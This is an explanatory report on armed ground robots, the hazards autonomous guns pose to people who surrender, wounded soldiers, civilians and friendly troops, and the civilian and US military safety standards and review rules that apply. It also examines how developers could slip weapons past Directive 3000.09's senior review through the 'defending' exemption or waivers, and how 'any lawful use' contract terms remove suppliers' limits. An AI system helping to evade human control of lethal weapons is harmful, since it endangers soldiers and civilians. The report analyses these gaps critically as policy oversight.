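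Nobody reported that the Uran-9 had shot anyone by mistake, but an armed vehicle that its operator cannot control for 90 minutes is a serious hazard unless it reliably holds its fire. Russia still announced within about a year that the robot had entered service. The makers may have fixed the faults by then, but an army that had insisted on proof would probably have published results from more trials first.

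Israel has used remotely fired guns for much longer. From about 2008, it mounted machine guns on towers along the Gaza fence, and soldiers fired them from control rooms. On 7 October 2023, Hamas dropped explosives from small drones onto the towers and disabled cameras, communications and guns before its fighters crossed the fence. The guns failed by not firing, rather than by shooting the wrong people, and the army had too few soldiers nearby to take over.

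The Associated Press reported that in 2022 Israel installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank, over the Al-Aroub refugee camp and in Hebron. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use AI to follow a target that a soldier picks. The technology resembles the Ukrainian stations, but nearly everyone in view is a civilian. In Gaza, Israeli forces have driven old armoured carriers full of explosives up to buildings by remote control. An operator's control over such a vehicle protects residents only if the operator knows whether anyone is in the building or next door.

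### People the gun should not shoot

If a gun like the Droid's stood at the same crossroads and its software fired on any person it detected, four kinds of people would pose a test for it.

**A soldier who surrenders.** The law protects someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender and stops fighting. A person detector would still classify a soldier with his hands up as a person. Engineers could train software to look for raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth, but in real surrenders men crawl out one at a time, some with their hands hidden, and an enemy may pretend to surrender to get close. The operator of the robot at the dugout in July 2025 could use the context of the whole attack to help interpret what the Russians did.

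Timing matters as much as recognising a surrender. Dropping a rifle and raising both arms takes several seconds, so a gun that fires within one second of detecting someone leaves no time to surrender. The soldier also has to know that the gun is there. In July 2026, Russian soldiers under fire didn't realise that robots were shooting at them. Human gunners and artillery crews often kill people who had no chance to surrender, and the law generally allows that. But an expendable robot could call out through a loudspeaker and hold fire for ten seconds. Geneva Call's guidelines similarly suggest that crews use drones and robots to pass on instructions for a safe surrender.

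On a thermal camera, a wounded soldier lying down may look like one taking aim. Software that reacts to movement would ignore a wounded man while he lay unconscious and fire when he tried to crawl to cover. It would also need to recognise when its own shots had left someone unable to fight, because a tracker that stays locked on a falling target will keep the gun pointed at him. A human operator can also misjudge whether someone is wounded, but can wait or ask a drone crew for a second view.

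Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainian forces operate among civilians, including children and elderly people, and that letting robots decide to kill there would be "a very dangerous development". Smith considers telling civilians from combatants the hardest technical problem, and therefore argues that letting a machine select targets is easier to justify in areas where a commander can more safely assume that everyone is hostile. Wood similarly argues that reliability depends on the setting.

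A resident may return to an empty area for a relative or livestock, and software that relies on a boundary drawn days earlier will treat that person as a soldier. Geneva Call's guidelines recommend using autonomous systems only where crews know how many civilians are present, can keep watching and can intervene. Jamming is the main reason for wanting an autonomous gun, but it also makes it harder for crews to watch and intervene reliably.

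Ukrainian soldiers sometimes walk many kilometres to and from their positions, often at night and covered in mud. A radio tag could identify them to the gun, but tags break, batteries run out and the enemy can jam or trace the signal. Suppose four Ukrainian soldiers pass the crossroads separately in 45 days and their tags work 95% of the time. The chance that the gun fires on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. With 100 such guns, the army should expect around 20 mistaken attacks on its own soldiers in six weeks.

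Commanders could reduce that risk by keeping everyone away from the gun, as they seem to have done at the Droid's position, where no soldiers were stationed. But the robot went back to its mechanics every two days. An autonomous gun on the same schedule would drive up to its own crew 22 times with ammunition on board. The crew would want a switch that physically disconnects the trigger, and confirmation that the switch had worked before they came into view.

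An operator can get all four cases wrong, especially when the picture is bad or there are too many requests. But the operator adds information from outside the camera's view, such as a radio call that a patrol is late, and can treat an odd scene as a reason to stop.

### The accident record

Public accounts of Ukraine's armed ground robots don't include a confirmed case of one shooting a Ukrainian soldier or a civilian by mistake. The closest events are the stuck explosive robot at Lyptsi and a night-time field test near the front in November 2025 that turned into a real fight. Khomenko reports in *Ukraine's Machine Gun Ground Drone Ambushes Russian MT-LB in Point-Blank Assault* that a robot with a heavy machine gun met a Russian armoured carrier and opened fire at close range. The fight went well for the Ukrainians, though the crew was still testing the robot.

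Databases of AI incidents are of little help. The OECD's monitor lists the 45-day mission as an incident, in *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), because an AI system harmed people, even though the gun did what its crew wanted. A search for "military robot" will therefore find successful attacks but miss any accident that a unit did not disclose.

The lack of publicly reported accidents proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If 2% of Ukraine's robot missions from January to October 2026 involved combat, there were about 3,400 combat missions. If every accident became public, the lack of reports would mean, at 95% confidence, that there was fewer than about one accident per 1,100 combat missions. If only one accident in ten became public, that upper limit would rise to about one per 110, or about 30 accidents in those ten months.

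One in ten may be too high, because the best evidence is usually the unit's own video. Records may attribute a soldier's death near a robot to enemy fire, and Russia's claims about Ukrainian mistakes are hard to trust or check. Faults in armed robots have become public mainly when someone disclosed them, as Fahey did with SWORDS and Anisimov did with the Uran-9.

Accidents are harder to hide in peacetime, when there is no battle to explain the deaths. In October 2007, an automated anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise and killed nine South African soldiers. The deaths immediately became national news, and the authorities investigated. The gun was not a robot vehicle, but the accident shows that a powered gun can kill many friendly soldiers within seconds.

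The lack of reports is some evidence against frequent, spectacular failures, such as robots regularly firing on their own side, because soldiers talk, post videos and complain freely even about loose antennas and broken wheels. It doesn't rule out occasional mistakes, and it provides almost no evidence about autonomous fire, because people made the decisions on nearly all of those missions.

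## What civilian and military safety standards require

The main civilian robot standards don't cover battlefield robots, but US military robots are subject to a detailed Pentagon standard for finding and rating hazards. A factory robot's safety controls have to meet a limit on dangerous failures, whereas a US military robot needs an official to accept whatever danger remains. Ukraine also has an approval process, but there is much less public evidence that it sets a limit on dangerous failures or requires an official to accept the remaining danger.

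### Robots in factories and public places

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself, and the second covers the robot after installation in a production line. Both parts assume a workplace closed to the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult.

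Many of the clauses deal with robots that move when they should be still. They cover unexpected start-up, an interlock that blocks a restart until somebody resets it, and a single point of control, so that two people cannot command the robot at once. The robot also needs an emergency stop that a person triggers and a protective stop that a safety device triggers, for example when someone opens a gate in the fence. In reduced-speed mode, the robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second (0.9 kilometres per hour), according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. A supply robot could keep to that limit while soldiers unload it, but a 15-kilometre run would take almost 17 hours.

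A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers robots that care for people or work in physical contact with them. A new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the standard to professional and commercial service robots, but it was still a final draft in June 2026.

None of these texts covers military robots. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a summary of the industrial standard's scope, lists military, underwater, space and medical robots among the exclusions. ISO (2014) excludes military robots from the personal-care standard, as well as any robot faster than 20 kilometres per hour. An ISO working draft of requirements common to all robots also excludes defence.

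An army can voluntarily use a standard that excludes its robots. The 2014 text, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, includes a note that its safety principles can be useful for the excluded robots. An army could write a civilian limit into a purchase contract, but nobody outside the army can make it do so. Factory-robot makers have a stronger incentive to follow standards. In September 2026 the EU listed the new ISO 10218 as a harmonised standard, so regulators presume that a robot built to it meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

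### Limits on dangerous failures

The numerical limits in civilian practice come from functional safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, defines this as the safety that active systems achieve by responding to hazardous situations. For example, a sensor in a factory might detect an open gate and send a signal to a controller, which triggers a switch that cuts power to the robot's motors. Engineers call this whole chain a safety function.

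Two international standards grade safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. ISO 13849 uses performance levels a to e, which IDEC's *Group safety standards / ISO13849-1* sets out. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. The table gives the ranges for functions that operate often or continuously.

| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
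|---|---|---|
| From 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | – |
| From 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 |
| From 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 |
| From 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 |
| From 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 |
| From 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | – | SIL 4 |

The required level depends on a risk assessment. Under ISO 13849, the designer considers how badly a failure could injure someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. The new ISO 10218 sets default levels for common cases. A protective stop should reach level d or SIL 2, and an emergency stop should reach level c or SIL 1. A designer can choose a different level only after a fuller risk assessment.

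Nobody can prove such low rates just by running a robot. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours, testers would need about three million hours of operation without such a failure, or 342 years on a single machine. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from data on the components and from how the circuit connects them.

Suppose a stop circuit has three components in a row, each with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years. Their failure rates add up, so the circuit averages one dangerous failure every ten years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which meets only level a. Better components lengthen the mean time, but ISO 13849 generally caps the value for one channel at 100 years. At that cap, a single channel without self-checks still has about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, slightly too many for level d. A designer who needs level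 d has to add a second channel or automatic fault detection. Foster-Miller made a similar change to SWORDS, duplicating the wiring on every circuit after a loose wire had let the robot move.

A second channel helps little if one event can disable both. ISO 13849 scores designs on a checklist of precautions against such common-cause failures and requires at least 65 points out of 100. Typical causes are overheating and electrical surges. A ground robot with a hastily soldered satellite terminal may be more exposed to these than the machine its maker assessed.

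The limits also depend on what counts as a dangerous failure. If a factory robot's stop circuit halts the machine for no reason, production suffers but nobody is hurt, so engineers class the failure as safe. Ukrainian soldiers complained about a cut-off switch that the robot's own motion could trip. Engineers would class that failure as safe too, but in the kill zone it could leave a wounded soldier exposed to drones. An army that adopted civilian limits would have to decide for each mission whether stopping is safe.

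### How the US military rates a hazard

The US military's standard is MIL-STD-882, published as the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Hall's 2017 argument for using existing safety reviews relied partly on it. The 2012 text is revision E, last changed in September 2023 according to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing. According to slides published by NDIA, a US defence-industry association, a technical group identified 62 gaps in it in 2024, and a revision F was to follow if officials approved one. A May 2026 supplement to the safety rules of the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to revision E.

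The standard applies when the government puts it in a contract. Engineers then list the system's hazards and rate each by severity and probability. Severity depends on the worst plausible result:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million.
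- **Marginal:** an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of at least $100,000.
- **Negligible:** a lesser injury or a smaller loss.

Environmental damage has its own criteria at each level. The probability levels are defined in words, and an optional appendix gives example numbers. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability (example values) | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
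|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The remote band spans a factor of a thousand, so a hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,100 gets the same rating as one with a probability of 1 in 900,000. According to NDIA slides on the standard's history, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to go down in steps of ten. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it seemed "unapproachable". It is a convention and is not based on a calculation of how much danger soldiers should face.

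Engineers then try to remove the hazard from the design. If they can't, they try to reduce the risk by other methods, starting with the most effective: a safer design, then protective devices, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard advises against relying on that last group alone for hazards that could kill or maim.

The right official has to accept the remaining risk before the hazard can endanger anyone. NDIA slides date this rule to March 2007, a few months before the armed SWORDS robots reached Iraq. The standard leaves the choice of official to a separate Pentagon instruction. Traditionally, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, the executive who oversees a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A user representative of equal rank to the accepting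 official also has to agree to serious and high risks.

Under the matrix, the loss of a $15,000 supply robot that breaks down and cannot be recovered counts as negligible. Even if this happens frequently, the risk is only medium, so the programme manager can accept it. The US standard therefore allows expendable robots, as long as their failures hurt nobody.

### One hazard under both systems

Suppose a supply robot weighing several hundred kilograms has stopped so that a soldier can unload it, and a fault makes it lurch forward. If its controls allow one such failure per million operating hours, an army that runs 1,000 of these robots for ten hours a day should expect one about every 100 days, or three to four a year.

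On the civilian scale, exactly one failure per million hours is level c or SIL 1. That is enough for the default emergency stop but just short of the level for a protective stop, which applies if a sensor must hold the robot still while a person stands in front of it. The designer would have to improve the circuit or justify a lower level with a fuller risk assessment. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures per ten million hours as another way for an industrial robot to qualify. At that limit, the same fleet would have one dangerous failure about every 226 days.

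On the military scale, the severity is catastrophic because the robot could crush someone. The probability level is harder to determine, because the standard lets a programme count mishaps per hour, per mile, over one item's life or across a fleet. The table uses the worst case, in which someone is always in the robot's path.

| Period considered | Expected failures | Probability level | Risk level |
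|---|---|---|---|
| One robot for one hour | 0.000001 | Remote | Serious |
| One robot for 40 hours | 0.00004 | Remote | Serious |
| One robot for 5,000 hours | 0.005 | Occasional | High |
| 1,000 robots for one year | 3.65 | Occasional ("will occur several times") | High |

The same fault could therefore go to officials at different levels. If the programme counted by the hour and engineers lowered the hourly rate to 0.9 per million, the risk would be rated medium and the programme manager could accept it, even though the danger had fallen by only a tenth. To guard against this, the standard requires programmes to record the numerical definitions they use, and its appendix advises them to state the size of the fleet.

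The period over which risk is measured is especially important for expendable robots. A robot that survives four ten-hour missions has little time to develop a rare fault, so its lifetime risk looks small. But if the army replaces each lost robot and keeps 1,000 running, soldiers still face a failure every 100 days. Counting failures across the whole fleet is a better guide to how many soldiers will get hurt.

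Someone stands in the robot's path only part of the time. If someone were there for 5% of operating hours, the fleet would have a failure with a person in the path about once every 2,000 days. One robot's probability of such a failure over a 5,000-hour life would fall to 0.00025, which would lower the risk from high to serious.

Designers could further reduce the risk of the robot moving while soldiers unload it by fitting a brake that holds whenever the power is off and a switch that disconnects the motors during unloading. They can't eliminate the hazard, because a robot needs motors. A warning buzzer would rank lower on the standard's list of preferred measures, and near the front it could also give away the soldiers' position. Training soldiers to stand beside the robot would help, but should not be the only protection.

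### Meeting a limit or accepting a risk

A designer whose robot's stop circuit misses a civilian limit must change the circuit or make a documented case for another limit. Under MIL-STD-882, the Army can still use a robot whose stop circuit poses a high risk if the top acquisition official accepts the risk and the users' representative agrees. No rating in the standard's risk matrix bars a system from use. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk circularly, as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation".

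This makes sense in war because an official who accepts a risk can weigh it against the alternative, which a limit on dangerous failures doesn't take into account. One robot lurching every 100 days is a small danger compared with sending soldiers across the kill zone on foot.

But the official can also judge badly, and the standard does not say how much military benefit justifies a given risk. It guards against recklessness mostly by requiring an identifiable person to sign, the developers to document the hazard, and the government to keep the supporting records for the life of the system. This works only if an investigator or a superior later reads the records and cares about what they contain.

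The civilian and military systems overlap. Civilian designers also make judgements when they set a required level, and Lundteigen notes that authorities, companies or society decide what risk is acceptable. Military engineers can borrow civilian methods. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that the military standard does little to define specific measures for each level of risk, and describes how a safety standard for cars can support it. An international standard for complex defence systems is in development, and BSI's *Systems engineering* (2025) is a British draft of its first part.

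Acceptance has a further weakness when the people in danger are outside the army. Engineers must consider a hazard's effects on the public, and an unintended civilian death counts as a mishap. But the standard requires outside agreement only from the users' representative, who can object on behalf of soldiers who will unload the robot, and nobody has the same role for the residents of a village it drives through.

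### When software creates the hazard

For software, MIL-STD-882 combines the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has over the hardware. Probability alone is not enough, because a programming mistake is present from the first day and appears whenever conditions trigger it, whereas engineers can estimate how often a wire will break from data on other wires.

Software falls into one of five categories of control. In the "autonomous" category, it controls dangerous hardware and nobody can detect a fault and intervene before an accident. In the "semi-autonomous" category, an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, or an operator has time to respond to a warning. The third category requires a person or another system to complete the command, with redundant safeguards against each hazard. In the fourth, the software only informs decisions, and in the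 fifth it has no effect on safety. The first two names resemble those in the US directive on autonomous weapons but have different meanings, because they also apply to brakes and steering.

The category determines how much checking the software needs. If a fault could kill someone, both autonomous and semi-autonomous software need an analysis of their requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. Having a supervisor who can interrupt the robot therefore doesn't reduce the checking required. Software in the third category needs all of the same checks except the code analysis.

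The third category requires redundant safeguards. If a gun fires only when an operator taps a screen but has no separate circuit for that command, it lacks those safeguards, and its software probably belongs in a stricter category. Ukraine's remote weapon stations could therefore need very thorough checks even though a person decides when to fire.

Under MIL-STD-882, a programme that doesn't complete the most thorough set of software checks must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing checks or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept the risk. An army in a hurry can therefore comply with the standard without properly testing an armed robot's software, provided a senior official takes responsibility for the risk.

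### What Ukraine approves and what units change

Ukraine's main check is the defence ministry's approval of a model for military use, often called codification because the model also receives a catalogue number. In outline, the maker submits technical documents, and trials test whether the robot performs as declared. Approval makes it easier for the state to buy the model in quantity. The ministry approved 67 ground robots in the first half of 2026, or between two and three a week.

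The ministry's announcements of new models usually list their load, range, speed and tasks, but rarely give a failure rate or name an official who accepted a known hazard. The approval files may contain these details. No public Ukrainian document appears to set a maximum rate of dangerous failures for ground robots.

If a robot model lurched forward once every 1,000 hours on average, a thousand times as often as in the worked example, a 50-hour trial would have about a 5% chance of exposing the fault. Civilian engineers would instead look for the fault in the circuit diagram and component data.

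Approval also covers a model, but units have probably altered the particular robots their soldiers work beside. Bidochko considers such local modification essential. Units can get additional equipment through Brave1 Market and install it themselves. A thermal camera, for example, can make a robot safer by letting the operator see a soldier in the dark, but modifications can also overload a power supply that the stop circuit needs. Some robots that units buy directly or receive from charities may never have gone through approval.

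Under MIL-STD-882, a programme office has to track changes in a system's hardware, software, users and missions. If a change raises the risk, an official has to accept the risk again. If a Ukrainian brigade needed such a decision for every new antenna, it would field few robots. A simpler rule could cover the changes that matter most, such as a new weapon station, an altered trigger or a different stop circuit.

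Bidochko says common standards let more than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supply what increasingly works as a single fleet. The standards she describes mainly help machines share controls, components and data, so two robots can both connect to DELTA even if one has much worse brakes.

Under Geneva Call's guidelines, a superior commander can authorise a launch even when safety points are unconfirmed, which may be the nearest Ukrainian equivalent to risk acceptance. That commander is much closer to the fighting than a US acquisition official and has less time to study the fault.

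### Military exemptions in EU law

The EU's AI Act also does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, excludes weapons and any machinery specially designed and built for military or police use.

The AI Act's exemption depends mainly on what a system is used for, while the Machinery Regulation's depends on what the maker designed it for, so a machine can be exempt from one and not the other. If an EU army bought a humanoid robot designed for car factories and used it only to carry ammunition, the AI Act would not apply to that use, but the Machinery Regulation could still apply to the robot because it was not specially designed for the military. If the army later lent the robot to a civilian rescue service, the AI Act could apply as well.

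Civilian rules are still unfinished, so armies could not simply copy them. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reviewed policies on robots that use AI and found that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlap in confusing ways. They also argue that existing rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous or continuously learning robots, because these can change after testing. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, mainly for civilian robots, and note that military robots deserve separate attention.

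According to the preamble to the AI Act, one reason for its military exemption is that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law requires a check on new weapons, but that check differs in kind from a safety standard.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

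An armed robot can pass a safety review and fail a legal one, or the reverse. A legal reviewer considers, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. These rules mainly protect civilians and enemy soldiers, so a once-in-a-million-hours risk that the robot lurches into its own crew would hardly affect the review. A robot with excellent brakes and wiring could still fail if its software had no way to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

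Article 36 sets no numerical threshold for reliability, which gives reviewers wide discretion. Suppose tests suggest that an autonomous gun's software mistakes one civilian in 1,000 for a soldier. One state might approve the gun for a fortified area that civilians have left, while another rejects it altogether. The setting can justify different decisions, but a state doesn't have to publish its reasoning or submit it to an outside body. Only a minority of states are known to have a formal review procedure.

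The duty is also hard to apply to equipment that changes as quickly as Ukraine's robots. A cargo robot becomes a weapon when a unit bolts a machine gun to it, although the army's lawyers may already be familiar with both parts. A software update that let the gun fire without the operator's command would be a much bigger change, even if the robot looked the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review an existing weapon again when a modification alters its function. The army's own procedures determine whether a lawyer sees such an update before a crew installs it.

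## Whether the rules on autonomous weapons are being loosened

The Pentagon had published no new standards for autonomous weapons by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline in a presidential order to update them. But it has been speeding up purchases of uncrewed weapons and has proposed cutting the budget of the office that oversees realistic weapons testing by two-thirds. The rules could therefore weaken in practice without any change to their wording.

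### What the 2023 directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules now in force. It requires any weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions to be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For an armed ground robot, that should mean jamming, decoys and people trying to fool its cameras. The directive sets no maximum rate of wrong attacks, but the tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask an operator before continuing. Developers also have to make failures unlikely and limit the damage from any that occur.

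Testers also have to check later changes to a weapon. The directive treats a weapon as a set of operating states. Suppose a gun robot can hold fire, track a target or shoot, and only an operator's command moves it from tracking to shooting. If a software update adds a "link lost" state in which the robot may shoot by itself, testers have to find out how it behaves in that state. The update also changes how the robot can move between states, so the whole robot may have to repeat its operational tests. The Pentagon's director of operational testing decides how much retesting a weapon needs.

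Designs must also let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it manually. An officer who studied a crossroads, judged that civilians had left and switched on an autonomous gun for two hours might satisfy the rule without approving individual shots.

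Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check the test plans and later the results, along with the legal review and the safeguards against failure. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets can require a new review.

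### Ground robots outside the senior review

Nearly every ground robot now at the Ukrainian front would fall outside this review if the US directive applied there.

| Ground robot | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed cargo robot, however it drives | No | No |
| Gun robot whose operator selects each target, however it drives | Yes, if software helps with the shooting | No |
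| Supervised gun that shoots at drones attacking its own robot | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots at drones attacking a staffed base | Yes | No |
| Gun that selects and shoots soldiers by itself | Yes | Yes |

A weapon that doesn't need the senior review still needs testing. The Droid's software finds and tracks people, so in US service it would have to work despite jamming and decoys. The directive might not apply at all to an explosive robot that an operator steers into a bunker, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

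The exemption for guns that defend uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023 and covers attacks on equipment, not people. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon on a supply robot could count as defensive. If the robot came near enemy tanks, it could fight them, even though tanks have people inside. The exemptions also cover guns that protect a base or a crewed vehicle, but they don't mention guns that protect soldiers on foot. A developer could perhaps avoid a review by describing such a gun as protection for a robot beside the soldiers.

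The 2023 revision also widened the exemption for defending bases. The weapon no longer has to be at the base it defends, and its supervisor can be somewhere else too. If the network fails, the weapon may keep firing and nobody would be able to stop it. The rules therefore loosened somewhat under the Biden administration. Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense that the revision also set out how officials should carry out a review, which the 2012 version had left unclear.

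Reviews may have been rare. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Either no weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review. By 2023 the Pentagon was telling campaigners that it couldn't comment on specific weapons.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Testing is still required, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it was good enough. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a recent law that requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

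### From "any lawful use" to NSPM-11

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so lawful uses can include them.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

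The dispute was about a supplier's limits and didn't change the directive. But those limits were an extra check, because a Pentagon official who waives a senior review can't waive a company's contract terms. If every supplier accepts "any lawful use", the remaining restraints are the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

The direct effect on ground robots is probably small for now, since their guns rely on software that detects and tracks targets rather than on large language models. Language models have been more useful for planning. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 US attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their reportedly outdated data labelled as a military facility. A person approving a strike may not notice that kind of error.

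On 5 June President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) describes it as an order to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews afterwards. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum also reversed several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements.

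The memorandum's stated aims included removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, it also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them. Yearly reviews are reasonable when the technology changes so quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy can be out of date in six months. But each review also gives officials a chance to drop a safeguard that slows them down.

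### The overdue revision

The 3 September deadline passed without a public revision, so there are no new testing or review clauses to compare with the old ones. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't have to notify the public.

The 2023 text is already partly out of date because it requires developers and senior reviewers to follow the manual for JCIDS, the requirements system that the Pentagon began to dismantle in 2025. Other safety references, including MIL-STD-882, remain. An update will have to replace the JCIDS reference, and the replacement could be stronger or weaker.

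Some outside proposals would make the directive stricter. A proposal in Just Security would more clearly define a "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack once an operator has selected it. If a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them individually. The problem would be worse for a ground robot, which might take hours to arrive. CSIS proposes extending the directive to software that selects targets for many weapons at once, even if it doesn't run on any of them.

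Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS he was not very worried about the next update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. The Army's caution with SWORDS supports that view, though such caution mainly protects soldiers. Horowitz also wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

### Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, doubted that 90 days was long enough to study the risks. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by the weapons or by AI targeting recommendations. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating hastily fielded weapons to hit friendly troops or civilians.

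An enemy would have a strong motive to cause such an accident, because the country where it happened might close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. The remaining questions were about civilians, including whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare had staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm.

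Gallego asked for details of the safeguards under any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". He was warning about what a revision might do, and his letter gave no example of a test that the Pentagon had already shortened. He asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that none had arrived.

### The administration's case for speed

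The bluntest version of the argument is in a strategy memo that Hegseth issued on 9 January. Basumallik and colleagues quote two lines from it, "speed wins" and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well an AI system does what people intend.

This reasoning, typical of an arms race, could be right for software that sorts maintenance records, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. It is much less convincing for a gun that picks its own targets. The strategy covers military AI in general, so it is evidence of the administration's attitude to risk, not of a decision to accept unreliable weapons.

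In a September speech announcing a new command for autonomous warfare, Hegseth argued that cheap, mass-produced drones and robots could defeat expensive older weapons. He compared them to the longbow, which an outnumbered English army used to beat heavily armoured French forces at Agincourt in 1415. The comparison is a fair argument for buying cheap weapons in quantity, but not for testing them less, since English archers knew their weapon very well.

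The Pentagon also denies that speed will remove people from decisions. A defence official told NOTUS that the military ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and said Directive 3000.09 has a similar rule. The official is wrong about the directive, which has an approval procedure for weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, but may be right about current practice. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it knew of no reports that the US had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also of no direct Pentagon denial.

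### The 2027 defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop an attack and take manual control. The weapons would have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

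The draft's supervision requirement might be stricter than the current rules, which let senior officials approve a gun that works without supervision. Under a strict reading, the draft would prohibit a robot that keeps firing after jamming cuts off its operator. The committee still wants more autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon in the draft to "maximize uses" of the technology.

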